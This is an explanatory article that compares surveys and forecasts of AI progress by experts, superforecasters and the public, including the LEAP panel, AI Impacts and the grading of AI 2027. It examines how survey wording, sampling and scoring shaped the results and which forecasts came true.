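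Some questions ask for the probability of an event, and others ask for low, middle and high estimates of a quantity, such as the share of work hours in which Americans will use AI in 2030. A forecaster who answers 9%, 18% and 28% sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. Each question comes with background data and resolution criteria. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute also gives prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

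### What the three groups expect

The table gives each group's median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The first four rows date from 2025, and the others come from reports published in 2026. ForecastBench tests AI systems' forecasts against a score that superforecasters set in 2024.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
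| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| World capacity of very large data centers, end of 2030 (36 gigawatts in 2024) | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Year AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
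| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year that length reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

The public usually expects slower progress than experts do, but it gave the earliest date on the small-company question. The small-company and data-center figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on most of the 2025 questions where the two groups differed, but in the 2026 reports they gave earlier dates than experts for all three milestones in the table.

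Superforecasters have raised their forecasts of AI's importance. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. In nine months, the gap between superforecasters and experts halved, while the gap between the public and experts grew. These changes don't show that anyone's forecasts became more accurate, although early results suggest that experts had underestimated progress on some tests.

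#### The 2050 forecast for AGI

The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is fair only if readers know the definition and the condition attached to it. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, by 2025 standards. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that could replace most accountants and programmers but not most judges would not count.

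The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% of 50%). Under the same assumption, their median answers give a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are rough, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people, but they show that leaving out the condition makes AGI sound several years closer.

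Even the conditional date is much later than the forecasts of AI company leaders, who in 2025 predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The expert panel's forecasts support neither proponents who cite those dates nor skeptics who call AI a fad. The average expert gave AI a 35% chance of matching electricity in importance by 2040, and another 35% chance of exceeding it.

### Uncertain people who also disagree

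Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in the forecasts came from experts disagreeing with one another, and how much came from each expert being unsure. They fitted a probability curve to each expert's three values, combined the curves, and split the variance of the result:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' averages

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Suppose two experts forecast a percentage. One forecast averages 10 and the other 30, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10 squared, or 100. The two averages are each 10 points from their midpoint of 20, so the variance between them is also 100. Half of the total variance of 200 therefore comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from the disagreement between them.

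The real results were close to that. Across all the questions where the split could be calculated, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. If the experts all agreed on the average but each stayed as uncertain as before, the overall standard deviation would fall by only about 30%, because the square root of 0.49 is 0.7.

The proportions vary with the question and the date. For the share of work hours in which Americans use generative AI, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in forecasts for 2030, so disagreement among the experts accounted for a larger share in the 2030 forecasts. All these percentages depend partly on the shape of the curves, because three values give little information about how likely a forecaster considers extreme outcomes.

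The typical expert on the panel could sincerely say that skeptics and proponents might both turn out to be right, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a field split into two confident camps. But individual experts disagree widely. When the institute asked in 2025 for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. After the Riemann proof of November 2026, the higher forecasts look better.

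### The public expects less from AI and fears it more

Ordinary people aren't relaxed about AI, even though they forecast slower progress. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts between August and October 2024. Pew found the experts through AI conferences.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
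| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Government regulation may not go far enough | 56% | 58% |

Many members of the public expect slower AI progress than experts do, but also more harm. Under Newton's two labels, they would belong under "weak and dangerous". Experts and the public agree that the government may do too little.

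LEAP asked a similar question in spring 2026, and 57.5% of its experts expected a positive effect on the country, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. Among the public, 42% of LEAP's respondents expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of Pew's. Attitudes may have changed in the year and a half between the surveys, and the two organizations may have offered different answer choices. Another likely reason for the difference is that LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who enjoy taking part in demanding online studies. Weighting can make such a group match the country by age, income and party, but its members will still be more interested in technology than many other people. LEAP may therefore understate the gap between experts and the public.

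The gap between experts and the public also depends on the subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults whether AI systems would come to have experiences of their own, such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. Across all answers combined, the two groups did not differ significantly in when they expected this to happen. They disagreed more about whether developers should ever choose to build such systems, with 41% of the public and 17% of researchers saying they never should.

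### Eight years of asking AI researchers

The numbers journalists quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences four times. Its questions have stayed nearly the same (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the results show how opinion has changed. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A separate question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation.

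| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | not asked |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The expected date for every task moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the year most researchers first saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the end of 2024 it had moved another five years earlier, so citing the 2022 survey as current expert opinion gives a date 17 years too late.

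AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest results in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The respondents had not yet seen GPT-5 or the events of summer 2026. The early date is useful in one way, because Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack could not have influenced the answers. The results therefore show that worry about catastrophe was already common among researchers before it dominated the news.

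In 2024, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%. The average was higher, at 18%, because a minority gave very large numbers. About a quarter answered 25% or more. The question also covers a future in which people survive but have lost control for good, so none of these figures is the chance that AI kills everyone.

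### Who answers

AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses to take part in the 2024 survey, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analyzed 1,580 responses. As with Severin Field's survey, which had a similar response rate, worried researchers may have been more willing than others to reply.

This effect can be strong in some much smaller samples. Organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the altered wording and the passage of time may also have contributed.

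A series of filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also relies on an unrepresentative sample, as its makers concede. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers approached people through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Such interviews can help explain why some insiders are afraid, but they can't be used to estimate how many share that fear.

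Staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented in the larger surveys. AI Impacts finds researchers to survey through their published papers, and these companies now publish less. LEAP listed 1,640 people in the industry, but only 57 took part. The institute weights the answers of the few lab employees who respond to represent the rest, which works only if both groups hold similar views.

Murphy and colleagues found almost no difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry. This doesn't show that working at an AI company has no effect on what people expect, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found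 that academics were more skeptical than lab researchers that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities. Their sample is too small to settle the matter, but it includes the people the surveys mostly miss.

### How wording moves the date

In the AI Impacts table, researchers in 2024 expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098. This 56-year gap is puzzling because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

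In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", both in the definition of machine intelligence and in the question about occupations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, say that the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as ability. That would explain a long delay, but it contradicts the instruction. Respondents may have ignored the instruction. They may also have pictured a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation", and something more like a test question when they read "task".

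AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear. Until someone explains it, a proponent who quotes only 2042 and a skeptic who quotes only 2098 both mislead their readers, because both dates come from the same survey.

Forecasts can also depend on whether a survey fixes the year or the probability. Dreksler and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to estimate either how likely AI is to have experiences of its own by a given year, or the year by which this will be 90% likely. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both questions. But researchers asked about 2100 gave a median probability of 70%, while those asked when the probability would reach 90% gave a median year of 2100.

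Part of the reason is that the fixed-probability version didn't let people answer "never". Someone who thought AI had at most a 60% chance of ever having experiences still had to name a year in which the chance would be 90%. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a complete probability curve to each person's answers, the two versions no longer gave significantly different median dates. Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of wording effect can move AGI forecasts by 10 to 15 years. In LEAP, respondents avoid the "never" problem because they first say whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and only then say when.

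Wording can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. People who gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The examples may have pushed people toward tiny numbers, and a percentage scale may discourage answers far below 1%. Either way, many members of the public don't seem to have a definite number in mind.

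The definition of AGI matters just as much. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI more loosely than LEAP does, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small, and the results don't necessarily contradict LEAP's forecast of 2050, because the respondents were forecasting a much easier milestone.

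### A share of votes reported as a probability

In its first round, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

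But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. Critics pointed out that this forecast share of votes is not the probability of the scenario.

Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that AI will advance so fast that 95% of panelists will choose "rapid", and thinks that otherwise only 5% will. The average share she expects is:

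0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 5% = 68%

This is close to her real probability of 70%. But she might reasonably give the most likely share instead, 95%. Another forecaster might be certain that AI will end up halfway between "moderate" and "rapid", and that panelists will split evenly between the two. He would answer 50% for "rapid" although he has no doubt about what AI will do. Nobody can tell from the published 23% how the experts arrived at their answers.

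One member of the research team at first defended calling the figures probabilities. He explained that using the panel's later judgment as the correct answer allowed the institute to score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, since no official statistic will ever record whether progress was "rapid", but it doesn't make the answer a probability.

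The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording in early December 2025, about three weeks after publication. Few participants in the AI debate correct a headline result so quickly. The corrected *Introducing LEAP* says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. In an update there, a reader credits the pseudonymous writer titotal with fully analyzing the error and persuading the institute to act.

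Critics also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and home robots could make coffee and load some dishwashers. Someone who expected AI to stall had no option matching that view. The team replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. It added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

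This reply is a sound defense of the survey itself, though listing three kinds of progress may still have led people to expect more progress. It doesn't justify the first report's summary of the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which gave readers no indication that the scenario included robots doing housework.

The mistake weakens the claim that experts reject the AI companies' timelines, because the 23% was among the main evidence for it. The claim still holds, because the AGI question of spring 2026 also supports it. That question also relies on the panel's later opinion, but its answers are real probabilities, since respondents estimated how likely it is that more than half of panelists will agree.

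#### Good Judgment's complaint

In 2026 Good Judgment, the company that had supplied the superforecasters, accused the institute of another misleading summary. The institute had written in a blog post that superforecasters were "the most bullish group" on AI's ability to forecast, because they expected it to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replied that many who gave an early date had also explained why beating that score would mean little, and that the blog post omitted those explanations, although the full report included them.

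The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems answer different questions, many of them about weather, sports and financial data, where access to data helps a great deal. They also get many chances to beat the score. If a system has a 5% chance of beating it by luck in each two-week round, and the rounds are independent, it has about a 74% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

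Good Judgment is right that the omitted passage changes what "bullish" implies, since someone can expect a milestone soon because its criteria have become easier to meet. But the blog post did say that forecasters disputed the milestone's significance, and the dates it gave were correct. Good Judgment also has a financial interest in the question, because it sells human forecasts.

### What people think other people believe

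People in a debate respond partly to what they think others believe, and they are often wrong about it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 480 people in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, respondents gave their own opinions and estimated how many of the others would agree.

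Only 17% of the respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. The respondents had guessed that 47% would. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought ideas from linguistics still mattered. Researchers who doubted that bigger models were enough were then a large majority, but many of them probably believed the field was almost evenly divided.

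The survey is too old to show what these researchers believe now, but the reason for the misjudgment may still apply. The labs scaling up their models had the most impressive results and the most publicity, so their views were easy to mistake for those of the whole field.

Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern in May 2024, when they asked researchers and the public to guess when each group expected AI to have experiences of its own. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than people had given. They were more accurate about their own group, at least when the question fixed the probability and asked for a year. Researchers might therefore think that chatbots had misled the public about how soon AI would be conscious.

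Both studies found that people overestimated how bullish others were about AI. This can lead skeptics and proponents alike to mistake the proponents' view for a consensus. It is also a problem for LEAP's scenario question, which requires panelists to predict how other panelists will vote in 2030. A panelist may know a great deal about AI and still be wrong about the other panelists.

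## Whose forecasts of AI progress came true

Some of the expectations recorded in surveys are now old enough to compare with what happened. The oldest are about when human-level AI would arrive, and the newest are about test scores, company revenue and public opinion in 2025 and 2026.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was about twenty years away, with 34 of the 95 falling between 16 and 25 years. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem important but falls too late to embarrass them during their career. Another theory held that AI researchers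 predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test this theory fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they had apparently read it as showing whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of predictions by people working on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Among people who were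 neither AI researchers nor futurists, half the predictions were for more than 75 years ahead.

So the groups did differ, but that doesn't show which group was right, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The correction doesn't change the finding that forecasters often say "twenty years", because the count of 34 doesn't depend on the faulty column. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions which had already failed had a similar spread of waiting times to the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its deadline was fairly short, which excludes, for example, a 1985 prediction that AI was fifty years away.

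Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor predictions still holds. People get better at a judgment when they soon learn whether they were right, but people who in 1970 predicted human-level AI had learned by 2012 only that it hadn't arrived. Armstrong and Sotala added that progress is especially hard to date when it needs a new idea. For example, they thought the age of the Riemann Hypothesis suggested that a proof was probably not close, but one came 14 years later.

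### Two tests, scored every June

Forecasts of next year's score on a fixed test can be checked much sooner than long-range predictions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for such forecasts through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Two of the four tests, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

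The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports a score of 50.3% on the 2022 date, so models took one year to reach the level the forecasters had expected in four. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. They had given scores this high a very low probability on both tests. Progress on a video test was also somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers still work after someone has altered a picture to fool them. That is only one question, but it is the closest of the four to the reliability that skeptics say AI lacks.

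Google published Minerva, the model that set the record on MATH, on the day the forecasts came due. The best score until then had been about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, did worse than the Hypermind crowd and called his prediction "quite poor". Part of the problem was that Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Lifland estimated a chance of about 40% that this limit had pushed the MMLU result outside his stated range. Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done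 even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

Experts' forecasts were more accurate in the second year. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%. Steinhardt published his own forecasts this time, and the results on both MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of his ranges. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt judged that AI experts in a separate tournament were doing better than the superforecasters in it. He acknowledged that his success was based on only two questions.

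He thought experts looked better this time partly because he was judging written probabilities with some money at stake, whereas the year before he had relied on what colleagues told him in hallways. Most public statements about AI, from skeptics and proponents alike, are closer to those informal remarks.

Some people also had an unfair advantage. A participant in both contests said he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before its release. People close to the labs can therefore be right about the near future for reasons outsiders can't check at the time.

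### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

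Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to that result and to the scores AI reached on three tests, including QuALITY, which measures comprehension of long texts.

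| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events were closely related, since a model that gets better at reasoning tends to improve on all of them. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, and the experts made a smaller version of it. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

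The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain it. Educated members of the public scored far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less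 accurate for climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may reflect better knowledge of AI, or just the optimism of people who work on a technology.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-changing quantities, so expecting little change was usually accurate, though predicting no change would have failed completely on the MATH benchmark. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

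#### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The tournament also made it possible to test whether people who were more worried about long-term risks forecast better than those who were less worried. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks, so the short-term results gave little reason to trust one group's long-term view over the other's.

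Skeptics therefore can't cite the superforecasters' general record as evidence that AI is safe, nor can proponents use the superforecasters' failure on MATH to show that it is deadly. But the test wasn't very sensitive, because the score combined questions about AI with others about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. It wouldn't show whether someone was good at forecasting AI but bad at forecasting hydrogen prices. Most of the AI questions may also have depended on the same few advances.

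More forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The criterion is clear, but it depends on one man's opinion.

### First results from the expert panel

LEAP, the monthly expert panel, is younger, and few of its questions have answers yet. In late 2025 its experts forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. On the hardest group of problems, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

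The number is less precise than it sounds because the group contained only 15 problems. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounts to two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two new ones. The problems also change over time and the best result counts, so later models get more chances to raise the score but can't lower it. The median expert's forecast was still too low, but a jump of three or four problems is poor evidence that AI is moving five years ahead of schedule.

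The panel's forecasts for longer software tasks also look low. For the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, the public's median forecast was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4 hours. By May, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had already recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than the public's median. The experts' median would also be too low if the record rose by 10% or more in the rest of the year.

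The Riemann proof probably also settles LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems, about a year after the experts answered it and long before its 2040 deadline.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared the numerical predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027* with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario.

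The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors later judged that the real lead was no more than two months.

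The scenario's least accurate forecast was of how much AI would speed up AI research. The forecasters had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. They told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. One of them told Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, that the forecast scored poorly mostly because the speedup started lower than they had thought, not because it grew more slowly.

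The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the grades. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The authors averaged by category instead so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this lowered the score of their own scenario.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. But they had removed the old predictions for mid-2025, including a very inaccurate one about a programming score, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up. Their largest error was now about public attention, as they had expected far more Americans to name AI as an important problem and the survey they used showed no increase. They also conceded that a chapter called "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government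 merges the country's AI projects, had not come true.

A pace of 65% or 90% is a miss for anyone who treated the scenario as a best guess. It is less clearly a miss for the authors, who didn't all treat the scenario that way. Lifland said on AXRP that the dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But in a reply to *My AI predictions for 2027*, a set of dated forecasts by a skeptic, one of the authors said the scenario had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he saw about a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower, as it has been. The title still makes it easy to take 2027 as the prediction, and few readers would have found his comment.

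That exchange is also a good example of a skeptic making testable claims. One of the skeptic's forecasts was that at the end of 2027, AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The author who replied agreed with most of the list, including that forecast. Results in mathematics from late 2026 have made it much harder to defend.

Other proponents were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* lists an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and a forecast by the AI developer Aidan McLaughlin that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's "o-series" models solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Neither happened. McLaughlin's general expectation did come true less than 11 months after his deadline, though with a different company's model and a mathematician's help. His forecast was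 closer to the actual date than many of the cautious ones, although most people would have called it absurd.

### The same people on tests and on the world

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate pessimists predict. If he is right, forecasters should tend to underestimate models' test scores and overestimate their effects on the world.

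Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario fits that pattern. Astral Codex Ten notes that he expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

A larger test gave a different result. At the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Most were early in their careers, and as a group they were far more bullish than the experts on LEAP. Half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something like human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate their forecasts were.

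| Measure | Latest figure in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (1 = expert reference score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
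| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

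Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. Many respondents doubted that a chatbot could give real help to someone with only basic training in biology. All three ratings rose. Together the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

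Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, came third out of the 421. She overestimated almost every test score and predicted revenue of $17 billion. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she called her errors "the reverse of the conventional wisdom".

For 2026 she predicted whether AI would be able to do ten specific tasks by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20% each, so she expected about five successes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores the predictions as of August 13. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. It was still far from being able to organize a wedding. She found the easier task of organizing a child's birthday party hard to judge. Of the two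 AI models she used to help with the scoring, one rated it as probably done but unrecorded, and the other rated it as not done.

She most underestimated AI's chance of writing a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal, which she had put at 20%. By August she thought AI had met the standard in spirit, though several people doubted it could write up the work clearly enough. Overall she felt milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That impression is based on ten tasks, but friends had told her in January that she was too bullish.

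### Were the questions fair?

The clearest underestimates of test scores come from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, AI Digest's readers were forecasting roughly the right pace, so these records don't support a simple rule that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects. The readers may have learned from the earlier surprises, or they may have been a group that expected faster progress and happened to be right that time. No one asked the superforecasters of 2022 the same questions, so it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

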